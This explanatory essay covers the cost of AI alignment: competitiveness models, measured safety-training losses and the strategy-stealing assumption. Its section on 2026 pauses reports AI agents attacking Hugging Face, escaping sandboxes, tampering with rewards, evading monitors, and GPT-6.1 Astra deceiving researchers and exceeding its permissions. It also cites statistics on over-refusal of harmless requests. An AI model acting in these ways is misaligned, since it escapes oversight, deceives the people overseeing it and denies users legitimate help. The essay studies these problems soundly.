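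Christiano therefore has a stricter criterion for success, which is that the fraction of resources that goes to alignment should fall towards zero as AI becomes more powerful. For example, a developer might spend $10 on alignment for every $100 of AI work, then $100 for every $10,000, then $1,000 for every $1 million. The fraction falls from 10 percent to 1 percent to 0.1 percent, even though the amount rises.

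The compounding model shows why this is attractive. A gap that shrinks fast enough does only limited damage, however long growth continues. If AIs reinvest their returns continuously and unaligned resources grow by a factor of G, the ratio of unaligned to aligned resources is multiplied by G to the power of the gap. With a constant gap of 10 percent, the ratio roughly doubles each time unaligned resources grow a thousandfold, without limit. If the gap instead starts at 10 percent and halves each time those resources grow tenfold, the ratio never exceeds about 1.6 times its initial value.

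The cost of safety along the way still matters. *Safety tax functions* treats this cost as varying with a technology's power. Some safety problems have a solution that stays cheap to apply, such as fire-resistant building materials. Others, such as computer security, need continuing work because new technology creates new weaknesses. Most combine the two, so costs peak and then settle at a lower level. The essay suggests that costs for AI will probably peak when it is mildly to moderately superintelligent.

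A method could therefore meet Christiano's criterion in the long run and still be too inefficient when it matters most. If the best AI doubles its resources every year, two years with a 50 percent gap raise the ratio as much as eleven years with a 10 percent gap. A developer with a lead could use it to get through the period when the gap is largest, but a developer without one would face that gap while level with its rivals.

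### When a lower standard is enough

Carlsmith asks only for "adequately competitive safety", so the alignment tax has to be low enough to compete with actual rivals. "Fully competitive safety" would also have to hold for increasingly powerful AI, up to the most powerful AI possible.

One of Carlsmith's reasons is that nearly everybody has an incentive to avoid losing control of their AI. Birch may be incautious because it doesn't know the risks or can't afford Alder's methods. In either case, Alder could show it the evidence and share the methods. This would not work on people who want AI to be as powerful as possible and don't care what it values. But Carlsmith points out that the systems such people build may care a lot about what their own successors value, and so become cautious themselves.

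Carlsmith's other reason is that people do not have to solve the whole problem alone. Once somebody has a safe superintelligent AI, it can help design the next generation, make safety less burdensome and improve cooperation between governments. If it can't find a safe way to build something more powerful, it can report that, and he doubts that humans would have done better without it.

The compounding model can show roughly when the lower standard is enough. Suppose safe AI needs ten or thirty years to end the race or close the gap, and unaligned AI must stay below 20 percent of the world's resources until then. The 20 percent limit is arbitrary, but any other limit would give a similar pattern. The largest gap that aligned AI can survive is then:

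| Unaligned share at the start | Length of the race | Best return 10% a year | Best return 30% a year | Best return 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 years | Any | Any | 55% |
| 1% | 30 years | Any | 44% | 20% |
| 10% | 10 years | 86% | 34% | 16% |
| 10% | 30 years | 29% | 12% | 5% |

"Any" means that unaligned AI would stay below the limit even if aligned resources did not grow. In the easiest cases, a developer could use a very inefficient system and still have adequately competitive safety. In the hardest case, aligned AI has to be 95 percent as efficient as the best AI. If the race never ends, the largest survivable gap shrinks towards zero, and adequately competitive safety becomes almost as demanding as fully competitive safety.

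Carlsmith recognises that by the time one developer has safe superintelligence, a rogue AI may already be loose, less cautious actors may hold most of the power, or the developer's safety methods may put it at too great a disadvantage in a race that is still going on. The developer would have solved the alignment problem under his definition but could still lose control of the future. The lower standard is therefore enough only if cautious developers start with most of the resources and can end the race fairly soon.

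It also matters whether safety makes the AI more expensive to build or to use. Carlsmith calls these development and deployment competitiveness. Suppose Birch spends $1 billion to train a model and $9 billion to run it. If safety doubles Alder's training cost, Alder pays $11 billion in total, a gap of 9 percent. If safety doubles the running cost instead, Alder pays $19 billion, a gap of 47 percent. Carlsmith gives the extreme example of a safety method that makes an AI run 1,000 times slower, so a one-minute answer would take almost 17 hours. Such an AI could hardly provide the help his argument relies on.

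Christiano and Carlsmith disagree less than their standards suggest. In a forum post, *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, Rose (2019) compares a developer of aligned AI to a maker of very safe cars, which do no good if nobody buys them. Christiano replied that customers care somewhat about safety, that legislators may regulate it, and that the leading companies may all choose to pay for it if it is cheap enough. If the leaders invest in safety, he thinks the world could survive aligned AI being less competitive by a margin in line with their lead. That is close to Carlsmith's lower standard, but Christiano sets a higher one for research because nobody yet knows how cautious the leaders will be or how far ahead they will get.

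### What the model leaves out

A less efficient system often can't do the same work for more money, although the model assumes it can. Nobody can beat a strong chess program by buying ten weak ones, and an aligned AI that can't find the flaws in a power grid's software may not find them with ten times the budget. For tasks like these, a small loss of ability can amount to an efficiency gap of 100 percent, even if the aligned system is nearly as good at everything else.

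In reality, no line separates 19 percent of the world's resources in unaligned hands, which the table above treats as tolerable, from 21 percent, which it treats as a failure. The efficiency gap that aligned AI can survive depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and the model can't be used to determine that. If attack is much easier, an unaligned AI with a thousandth of the world's resources might destroy the rest, even if its share was growing slowly. If defence is easier, an unaligned AI with 30 percent might be only a nuisance for centuries.

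Markets can also magnify small differences in efficiency. Suppose Birch and Alder both sell the same service for $100. Providing it costs Birch $95. Alder is 1 percent less efficient, so its cost is about $96 and its profit is 19 percent lower than Birch's. With a 10 percent gap, Alder would lose money on every sale. If companies grow by reinvesting profits, a 1 percent gap can slow Alder's growth by much more than 1 percent. The effect may be especially strong for AI because developers can make more copies of the best system, which leaves customers little reason to rent a slightly worse one.

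In some contests, the runner-up gets nothing. For example, when two trading firms spot the same opportunity, the quicker one may take all of it. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes competition on performance, cost and date (how soon a system is ready). Most contests involve all three to some extent. Christiano's model mainly covers cost. An aligned AI that is cheap and capable but arrives a year late could lose a contest in which the earliest system takes everything.

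The model also leaves out most of the reasons a smaller share is bad. At returns of 4.5 percent a year, Alder's owners keep getting richer even as their share of the world shrinks. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that if property were really secure, people could ignore AI risk and move slowly on their own land. But most of the universe's resources have no owner, and whoever develops faster will claim more of them, starting with those in space. People who fall behind may also be unable to defend what they have. He guessed that without competitive pressure the problem would still be perhaps a third as large, since most people want to be richer next year and would use AI as soon as it was practical.

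These omissions mostly make the survivable gap smaller, but one makes it larger. The model lets unaligned AI grow without interference. An unaligned minority with 1 percent of the world's resources needs chips, electricity and customers, and the majority controls most of these. The majority can charge the minority more, tax it or refuse to trade. It also benefits from larger markets and supply chains. If unaligned AI is only 1 percent more efficient, a slightly worse price for electricity could remove its whole advantage.

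To use this power, the majority must know who is using unaligned AI. A company that skimps on alignment and gains 1 percent in efficiency looks much like a company with slightly better engineers. A tenfold advantage may be easier for inspectors to spot, but a country that enforced the rules would also give up far more. The majority must also want to act, which is doubtful if most of its members are in Birch's position.

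## What alignment costs in current AI systems

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT. A performance tax is any loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time and payments to people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a raw model into one aligned enough to release.

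### What developers pay, and how often

OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 may be an example of a performance tax. It launched with strict safeguards that also hindered some legitimate uses, and more people adopted its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which had fewer safeguards. Leike points out that the products also differed in other ways.

For the other two taxes, his examples come from InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He guesses that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger. The process took about nine months for GPT-3, but OpenAI later needed only about three because it could reuse much of the data and code.

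Test scores do not translate directly into money, so Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If it must attempt every task twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100 percent, which is an efficiency gap of 50 percent. If it needs four attempts at one task in ten, the extra computing is 30 percent, because the model would have made one attempt anyway. Leike puts this tax at 40 percent because he counts all four attempts.

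A performance tax applies every time the model is used, while a development tax applies once for each model or method. Delay also occurs once per model, but it can keep a developer permanently behind. If Alder spends three months aligning every model and Birch skips the work, each of Alder's models comes out three months late.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) makes a distinction similar to Carlsmith's between building an AI and using it. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead would keep some of that lead while using it. It is performance-competitive if the finished AI can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. If Alder pays experts to check a million training examples, its method may not be training-competitive, but the finished model could still be capable and cheap to run. A method that needs an expert to approve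 every answer the model gives is not performance-competitive, even if training was cheap.

### Early losses and the first fixes

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of alignment taxes to Amanda Askell and colleagues, who in 2021 described how aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI presented InstructGPT, which they trained using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. At first, this training made the model worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI then mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, which removed most but not all of the loss.

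Later work found the same pattern. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which RLHF weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The study's best remedy was model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, such as those from before and after RLHF, but it still left a slight loss in performance.

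Losses also depend on how much data a developer trains on. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for helpfulness on a full set of human preference data raised its alignment score by 3.8 points but lowered its average on five general tests from 76.9 to 71.5. Training on only a random part of the data still raised the alignment score by 3.2 points, and the general average fell to 74.8, about two fifths of the loss from the full set.

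### Reasoning models

Much larger losses appeared in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took three such models with 32 billion parameters and trained them to refuse harmful requests. They used two sets of 1,000 examples. In DirectRefusal, each example has a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the examples contain long chains of reasoning. They then tested the models on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and counted harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts:

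| Model | Safety data | GPQA score, before and after | Harmful answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 58.6 → 35.4 | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 58.6 → 51.5 | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | DirectRefusal | 55.6 → 40.4 | 50.7% → 6.3% |
| DeepSeek32B | SafeChain | 55.6 → 54.5 | 50.7% → 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | 49.5 → 34.9 | 29.5% → 1.2% |
| LIMO32B | SafeChain | 49.5 → 41.4 | 29.5% → 30.5% |

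All three models came from the same base model, which scored 40.4 on GPQA before reasoning training. DirectRefusal therefore erased all the models' gains on this test from that training. SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's score by eight points without making it safer. s1.1-32B's average score across GPQA and two mathematics tests fell by 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain.

On eight high-end chips, training took only about ten minutes with DirectRefusal and fifteen with SafeChain. A developer who looked only at the development tax would have picked DirectRefusal and ended up with a much worse model.

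Huang and colleagues say the trade-off seems unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training as a separate stage. But their safety stage included no reasoning problems that could help preserve the models' reasoning ability. OpenAI had already found with InstructGPT that mixing in other data considerably reduces such losses. Huang and colleagues' experiment is therefore closer to a worst case than to what a careful developer would do.

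DeepSeek32B may have lost so little with SafeChain because another DeepSeek model wrote its examples. Huang and colleagues conjecture that training does less damage when the examples resemble what the model would write. Other researchers have tried taking safety examples from an existing reasoning model, or freezing, during safety training, the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

### Has anyone removed the loss?

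A newer method, from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, mixes safety problems with mathematics, programming and general questions. At each step, the safety problems suggest one small change to the model's parameters, gₛ, and the reasoning problems suggest another, gᵣ. If the two pull in opposite directions, so that their inner product gₛ · gᵣ is negative, the method removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning:

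new gₛ = gₛ − (gₛ · gᵣ / |gᵣ|²) gᵣ.

Suppose the model has only two parameters, with gₛ = (3, −1) and gᵣ = (0, 2). Their inner product is −2, so the formula changes gₛ to (3, 0). This keeps the full step of 3 that improves safety and removes the step of −1 that would make the model's reasoning worse. Sun and colleagues prove that any remaining damage is small if the steps are small, but the proof covers only the kinds of reasoning included in the training.

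They claim that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax, and their averages on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge nearly support this. The average rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion. It fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for a model with 7 billion, while five other training methods lowered the same model's average by 2 to 5.6 points. Some individual scores fell further. The 7-billion model lost six points on a programming test, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge.

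The formula explains only part of this success. When Sun and colleagues left it out, the 7-billion model scored 2.5 points lower on a mathematics test and 1.2 points lower on the programming test. When they left out the mixed data instead, its scores fell by 2.5 points in mathematics and 3.6 in programming. The older method of mixing in other data apparently helped at least as much as the formula.

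The tax also reappeared as needless refusals. Sun and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model harmless requests, many of which looked harmful at first sight. It refused 4.7 percent of them before safety training and 47.7 percent afterwards. Extra training on harmless requests lowered this to 22.3 percent. The good reasoning scores seem to come from the version without that extra training, because its safety scores match those reported with them. A customer whose request is refused gets nothing, even if the model could have answered it perfectly. Ordinary customers would see far fewer refusals than these figures suggest, since few of their requests look dangerous.

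*EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that making a model safer must make it less useful. The evidence supports this approach better than it supports the 2025 survey on trustworthiness, which defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss of general performance. Crude safety training can lower performance by 30 points and careful training by about one, though the studies used different models and tests. But nobody has yet shown that a model can become much safer without any loss.

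### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, some of the largest costs came from stopping work. In July, the OpenAI agents that METR later investigated attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then halted many research runs in which its best models could execute code or use the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success) on the models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that investigating the attack used $4 million to $15 million of computing, which is not much for a company of OpenAI's size.

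A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also barred internet access during training.

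Anthropic lost time to alignment problems before any of its publicly reported incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company threw away three days of training in February because its model Mythos Preview had begun to cheat. The model was writing notes in its code to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments, the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, faster than it could check them. It froze all changes to them in April and found problems in over 10 percent. That month it also began a company-wide effort to improve security, which took engineers away from new products.

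| Company | What stopped | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in summer | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted with new safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
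| Anthropic | Changes to training environments | About a month from April | Environments had to pass a new review before returning |
| Anthropic | Normal work of about 150 product engineers | From spring until early summer for most teams | Teams returned after meeting set criteria |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in summer | Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still paused |

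OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, about half of the seven weeks that a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. The pauses probably set OpenAI back by less than 25 days, because other research and product work continued and Anthropic was holding back some of its own training that summer.

Much of this work was security. A better sandbox (a sealed computing environment) limits what a model can reach without changing what it is trying to do. Anthropic attributes its July incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, which were willing to take harmful actions to solve a narrow task. Only part of this work can be attributed to alignment, because even perfectly aligned models would need protection against thieves and hostile users.

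The overhead from OpenAI's monitoring is easier to estimate. Automatic detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to systems that use more computing. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. Unlike the delay from a pause, this overhead recurs. If monitoring made Alder use 20 percent more computing than Birch on everything, Alder would have an efficiency gap of about 17 percent. However, OpenAI's estimate covers training and testing, and monitoring ordinary customers' use could add a quite different amount.

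### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also gave up a finished product when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, ahead of a launch planned for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays reports that the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, also relays reports that it fell short of safety standards.

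The fullest explanation of why OpenAI withheld the model comes from Saachi Jain, who is responsible for the company's safety systems, in Origo's Hungarian news report *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). According to Jain, the model did not stay reliably enough within its limits and permissions, and there were problems with how it described its work afterwards. OpenAI had designed it to work more independently and not give up when it met an obstacle. That persistence was part of the problem, but it was also a large part of what customers would have paid for.

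OpenAI will not release this version of GPT-6.1 Astra but may use the underlying model for further training. For GPT-6.1 Astra itself, the alignment tax was close to the maximum, because OpenAI had no aligned version to release. OpenAI could withhold the model partly because it had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime. A developer that was already behind and had no other good model would have found the decision much harder.

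### When alignment pays for itself

An AI that lies about whether it has finished a job is a bad product, so developers have commercial reasons to fix some alignment problems. In the classic example, InstructGPT, people on average preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, when both were given requests from OpenAI's users. The larger model contained more knowledge but had not been trained to help, so users had to coax useful answers out of it. Alignment made the smaller model more valuable, an effect called a negative alignment tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment could improve AI systems more generally.

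OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) similarly describes GPT-6 Astra as much more capable at cybersecurity than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and as the company's most aligned model to date. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 percent of cases, while Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks honestly. However, OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow down or stop legitimate work, including tasks that appear unrelated to cybersecurity.

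Some of Anthropic's spending probably also improved its products. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Models also learn little about doing a task properly when the task is broken, so a developer that cared only about performance would want to repair many of the same environments, though it might not have frozen all changes for a month to do it.

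These savings depend on customers noticing the problem. Users soon get tired of a chatbot that ignores their instructions. But if an agent does excellent work while quietly putting 1 percent of its effort into something else, they may never notice, and the developer earns nothing extra for fixing the problem.

### Letting AI do the alignment work

Costs could also fall if AI systems took over much of the research. Leike argues that these systems can be very inefficient because they do not have to win customers. Suppose the alignment work for a new model would cost 1 percent of the model's development budget if unaligned AIs did it. If aligned AIs need 1,000 percent more computing, the work costs 11 percent of the budget, which a developer could probably pay. Leike thinks that even a hundredfold tax might be acceptable in some cases, which in this example would make the alignment work as expensive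 as developing the model.

His calculation assumes that the tax does not rise much from one generation to the next. If the tax rises with each model, and each model also has to do the alignment work for its successor, the increases compound. If alignment research falls behind the rest of AI development, somebody also has to slow that development down. A method that worked for every future model would change the calculation, since developers would need to find it only once.

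Developers already automate some safety and security work. Sun and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade their models' answers during safety training instead of paying people to grade them. OpenAI's agents found software flaws in its research environments, and the company expects AI to do most of its security work soon.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the need for human judgment limits how much automated oversight can help. By spring 2026, it had automated the review of its training environments, but a person still had to decide how to handle each one the system flagged. The flags came in faster than people could deal with them, and some reviewers dismissed real problems as false alarms. Automated checks can also fail. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.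 OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

### Refusals are a narrow test

Most of the measured losses come from teaching models to refuse harmful requests, which is only loosely related to alignment in the full sense. A model could refuse all 1,000 of Huang and colleagues' harmful prompts and still lie to its user or keep resources for itself. It could also refuse a toxicologist's legitimate question about a poison, and so fail to do what its user wants. The problems reported with GPT-6.1 Astra might not have shown up in a refusal score.

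*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) illustrates how narrow the usual comparison is. It measures the downsides of safety in different languages by comparing four large models with "unaligned" versions of themselves, made by removing a single direction in the models' internal activity that is linked to refusal. This is a sensible way to measure the downsides of refusals, but the altered models presumably still try to help their users. That makes them very different from Birch's system, which works partly for its own ends.

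Teaching a model to refuse may also have a low alignment tax because the training leaves most of the model unchanged. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses the hypothesis that some safety training changes what a model refuses more easily than it changes the model's underlying knowledge and reasoning. Evidence from some models fits this hypothesis, but it does not show that safety training always changes only refusals.

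Tests of cheating come closer to measuring alignment, but a perfect score on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. GPT-6 Astra never cheated when OpenAI's test gave it the chance, but Origo reports that it sometimes went beyond its assigned task in simulated attacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Stronger models could be cheaper or more expensive to align. Fixed costs such as software and research become a smaller share of the total as the budget for each model grows, and AI may do more of the work. But Leike expects existing methods to stop working at some point, because people cannot reliably rate answers they do not understand. GPT-4o can probably tell whether a small model has refused to explain how to make a bomb, but it would be much less useful for judging whether a far more intelligent system had hidden a flaw in a power station design.

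The recent record is mixed. Anthropic used a few automatic detectors on Claude Sonnet 3.7 but later needed an automated review of every training environment, and that review was under strain by spring 2026. OpenAI's models improved considerably between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra on some safety measures.

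## Whether aligned AI can copy the strategies of unaligned AI

Aligned AI might lose its share of the world even if it were as cheap and capable as unaligned AI. Birch's unaligned AI can do things that Alder's aligned AI can't, such as threatening to kill people. Aligned AI keeps its share only if it can find a strategy about as good as any its rival might use.

### A majority can copy a minority

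If people with aligned AI control 99 percent of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls the rest, the people could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI. Each group could then gather more resources the way the unaligned AI does. All hundred players would start with equal resources and use the same strategy, so on average they should end up with equal shares, leaving people with 99 percent.

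The researcher Jessica Taylor proved a version of this in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her model, each player chooses an action and receives a share of the future. The shares add up to 1 and may depend on facts that nobody knows yet. The game is symmetric, meaning that if the players swapped actions, they would swap shares too. Taylor considers a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1. If the coalition knows the other side's strategy, it can secure an expected share of at least

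(k − 1)/k,

whatever the unknown facts turn out to be. Against a 1 percent minority, k is 100.

To prove this, Taylor divides the majority into k − 1 groups of the same size as the minority. Each group picks its actions independently, using the same strategy as the minority. Any people left over can do what they like. By symmetry, all k groups, including the minority, expect the same share, so the minority can expect at most 1/k.

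The guarantee is weaker for narrow majorities. A coalition with 66 percent of the players falls just short of two thirds, so the theorem guarantees it only half. One of Taylor's readers found games in which a majority gets less than its proportional share. In one, five players each pick red or blue, and each member of the larger group pays a dollar to each member of the smaller one. Two allies who pick different colours make money from the other three whatever those three choose. The three can't all copy this strategy, because splitting into pairs leaves one of them over. When the split is 99 to 1, this rounding problem nearly disappears.

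The symmetry argument gives minorities no guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, only the players who choose the most popular action receive anything. If there are 1,000 possible actions and a majority secretly agrees on one at random, each outsider has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing it, so the majority's expected share is at least 99.9 percent. The argument protects the larger side, which is the unaligned side in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's scenario, where only about ten of a hundred superintelligences are aligned.

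Taylor considers the worry that a small coalition could spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Her proof still holds, because each 1 percent group has to keep secrets only from outsiders, just as the minority does. She is less sure what copying would involve in practice. An AI in a port might get rich from shipping, but a group in the mountains can't do the same. The group would have to copy the way the AI turns its situation into a plan, and Taylor leaves open how anyone would work that out.

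### Influence that can wait

In 2019, Christiano named the idea behind this argument the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an equivalent strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for. For example, if an unaligned AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI can make the same trades and put the money in its owner's account.

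The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can start planning for them today. Christiano thinks people lose little by waiting to decide, since their decisions might change the date of space colonisation by decades, while the stars change over billions of years. The greater danger is that somebody else will have taken everything by the time they decide.

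The assumption lowers the goal for alignment research. Alder needs an AI that gathers influence as well as an unaligned AI could and leaves that influence with people while they decide what a good future looks like, so the AI doesn't need to know this itself.

Some plans don't produce flexible influence, the kind that could serve any set of values. Christiano's example is a parliament whose obscure rules happen to favour one set of values. People with other values can't exploit those rules in the same way, though a majority might be able to set up a different parliament. A minority also can't copy a majority's habit of working mainly with people who share its values, because fewer people share the minority's values.

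Christiano thinks the assumption is only approximately true, but close enough that researchers can start from it and look for exceptions. A large majority may not need the assumption to hold, since the majority can often stop a minority's harmful actions instead of copying them. Several readers found Christiano's list of exceptions so persuasive that they concluded the assumption was mostly false.

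### Where the name comes from

The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a mark anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. The extra mark can only help, and if the strategy ever calls for the square that mark already fills, the first player can mark another square at random. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. So the second player can't have such a strategy.

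This is only loosely related to competition between AIs. The proof covers two players who take turns, relies on the first player having an extra move, and doesn't show what a good strategy would be. Companies and governments act at the same time, start from different positions and can all gain or lose by different amounts. Taylor's theorem is a better match, but it too assumes a symmetry that may not exist in the real world.

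The word "stealing" also misleads people. One reader pictured a gunfighter who plans to copy his opponent's winning move and is shot before he can. In reply to a similar worry, Christiano said that an aligned AI would find the strategy itself, by the same kind of reasoning and at the same time as its rival, rather than by watching the rival and imitating it. The aligned AI would then not be a move behind, provided both sides know they are in a fight.

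### Eleven ways the assumption could fail

Christiano's list has eleven possible failures, which fall into six groups apart from one stray case:

| Cause | How people could lose influence | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment itself | They can build smart AI but can't make it work for them | The most important failure |
| Alignment itself | Institutions with goals of their own outcompete others | A real problem, but less serious than AI alignment |
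| Human vulnerability | Rivals threaten their lives or the ecosystems they need | Survivable, in the extreme case by storing people and reviving them later |
| Persuasion | Rivals change what an AI's user wants | Possibly a huge liability |
| Persuasion | Some values are easier to spread than others | More important than physical vulnerability, because it matters before AI is powerful |
| Persuasion | Each generation has different values from the last | About a tenth as worrying as other changes in values |
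| Threats and recklessness | A minority bargains by threatening everyone | No strong view, but it could be a big deal |
| Threats and recklessness | Rivals take risks that careful people refuse | Not a big deal |
| Coordination | Unaligned AIs find it easier to combine | Probably not a big problem |
| Competing preferences | People spend resources on the present | Mostly a small effect, but he isn't confident |
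| None of these | Civilisations like ours may exist in simulations, where influence works differently | Strange, but with no obvious advantage for unaligned AI |

Alder's AI has to keep its owners alive, both because they want to live and because they have to tell it what to do. An AI that cares only about paperclips could exploit this by threatening to release an engineered plague. The cost of protecting people depends mainly on how many there are. If protection took 5 percent of the economy's output today, it would take only 0.05 percent of an economy a hundred times larger with the same population. The danger is therefore greatest early on. AIs are vulnerable too, since they depend on power stations and chip factories.

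A rival may find it easier to persuade Alder's founder than to kill her. If the rival changes what she wants, her AI will loyally pursue the new goal. She could protect herself by speaking to other people only under tightly controlled conditions, but Christiano doubts that many people would accept this, since most would more readily avoid physical dangers than avoid each other.

To show how threats could work, Christiano imagines a 1 percent minority that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority's share falls from 99 percent to 50 if it gives in, but stays at 99 percent if it refuses and the minority doesn't carry out the threat. A majority that cared only about its expected share should refuse if it thought the chance of destruction was below about one half. The majority can't copy the strategy, because it could gain only one more percentage point. A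 reputation for never giving in might deter some threats, but it won't deter a minority that doesn't mind if the world ends.

An AI could also gain an advantage by being reckless. Suppose a technology makes its users grow faster but has a 1 percent chance per year of killing everyone. Careful people would reject it, since the risk reaches 26 percent over thirty years. An AI that didn't care about survival would use it and get ahead. Christiano is not very worried about this because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Fewer people want to cause extinction than would risk it, but he thinks the difference is too small to make accidents the larger danger.

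Unaligned AIs may also find it easier to work together. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples could agree to build a single successor that makes both in fixed proportions. Two groups of people who don't know what they want can't write down a compromise like this, so they need voting rules, courts and a lot of trust. Christiano, who credits Wei Dai with this objection, thinks that people who want flexible influence already have acceptable ways to share it, and that the AIs' advantage is at most what they gain by combining.

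Lastly, people want to use some of their resources now, while an unaligned AI may save all of its resources for the future. If the AI has 1 percent of the world's resources and people save a tenth of theirs, the AI holds about 9 percent of the total saved. If people save only a hundredth, it holds about half. Christiano expects the AI to gain this advantage only once, without compounding, and says the majority could take some of it back by taxing savers. Dai replied that even a single loss could be serious if people would decide, on reflection, that they should have cared more about the future.

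### Can an AI that defers to people plan far ahead?

In his main objection, Dai doubts that his "corrigible contender", an AI that accepts correction and follows its user's short-term preferences, can keep up with an AI that plans for the long term.

Suppose Birch's AI spends ten years buying land near power lines, developing a technology that will pay off late and building a reputation for honesty. If Alder's founder doesn't see why these things are valuable, an AI that does what she asks won't pursue them. Dai compares her to someone playing chess against a superhuman program. The player may know that the program is gaining an advantage, but her only recourse is to stop choosing moves herself and let her own program choose them all.

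Christiano answered that by short-term preferences he meant broader wishes, such as making money while keeping the user in control of it, or gaining influence that she can use later. An instruction to start a car company because cars are profitable would indeed leave the planning to the user. He also meant the preferences that the user would have on reflection. If Alder's founder would agree, after hearing the arguments, that the land near the power lines is worth more than this year's profits, her AI serves her by buying it now. In deciding which resources are worth having, the AI can use any information an unaligned AI could use.

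Dai still objected that Christiano had earlier described much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday or fixing a bug without causing new ones. He suspected that the narrow meaning of wishes made the AI sound safe, while the broad one made it sound competitive. Christiano replied that the narrow examples described steps in training, and that the finished AI would learn from the judgment of an even smarter AI.

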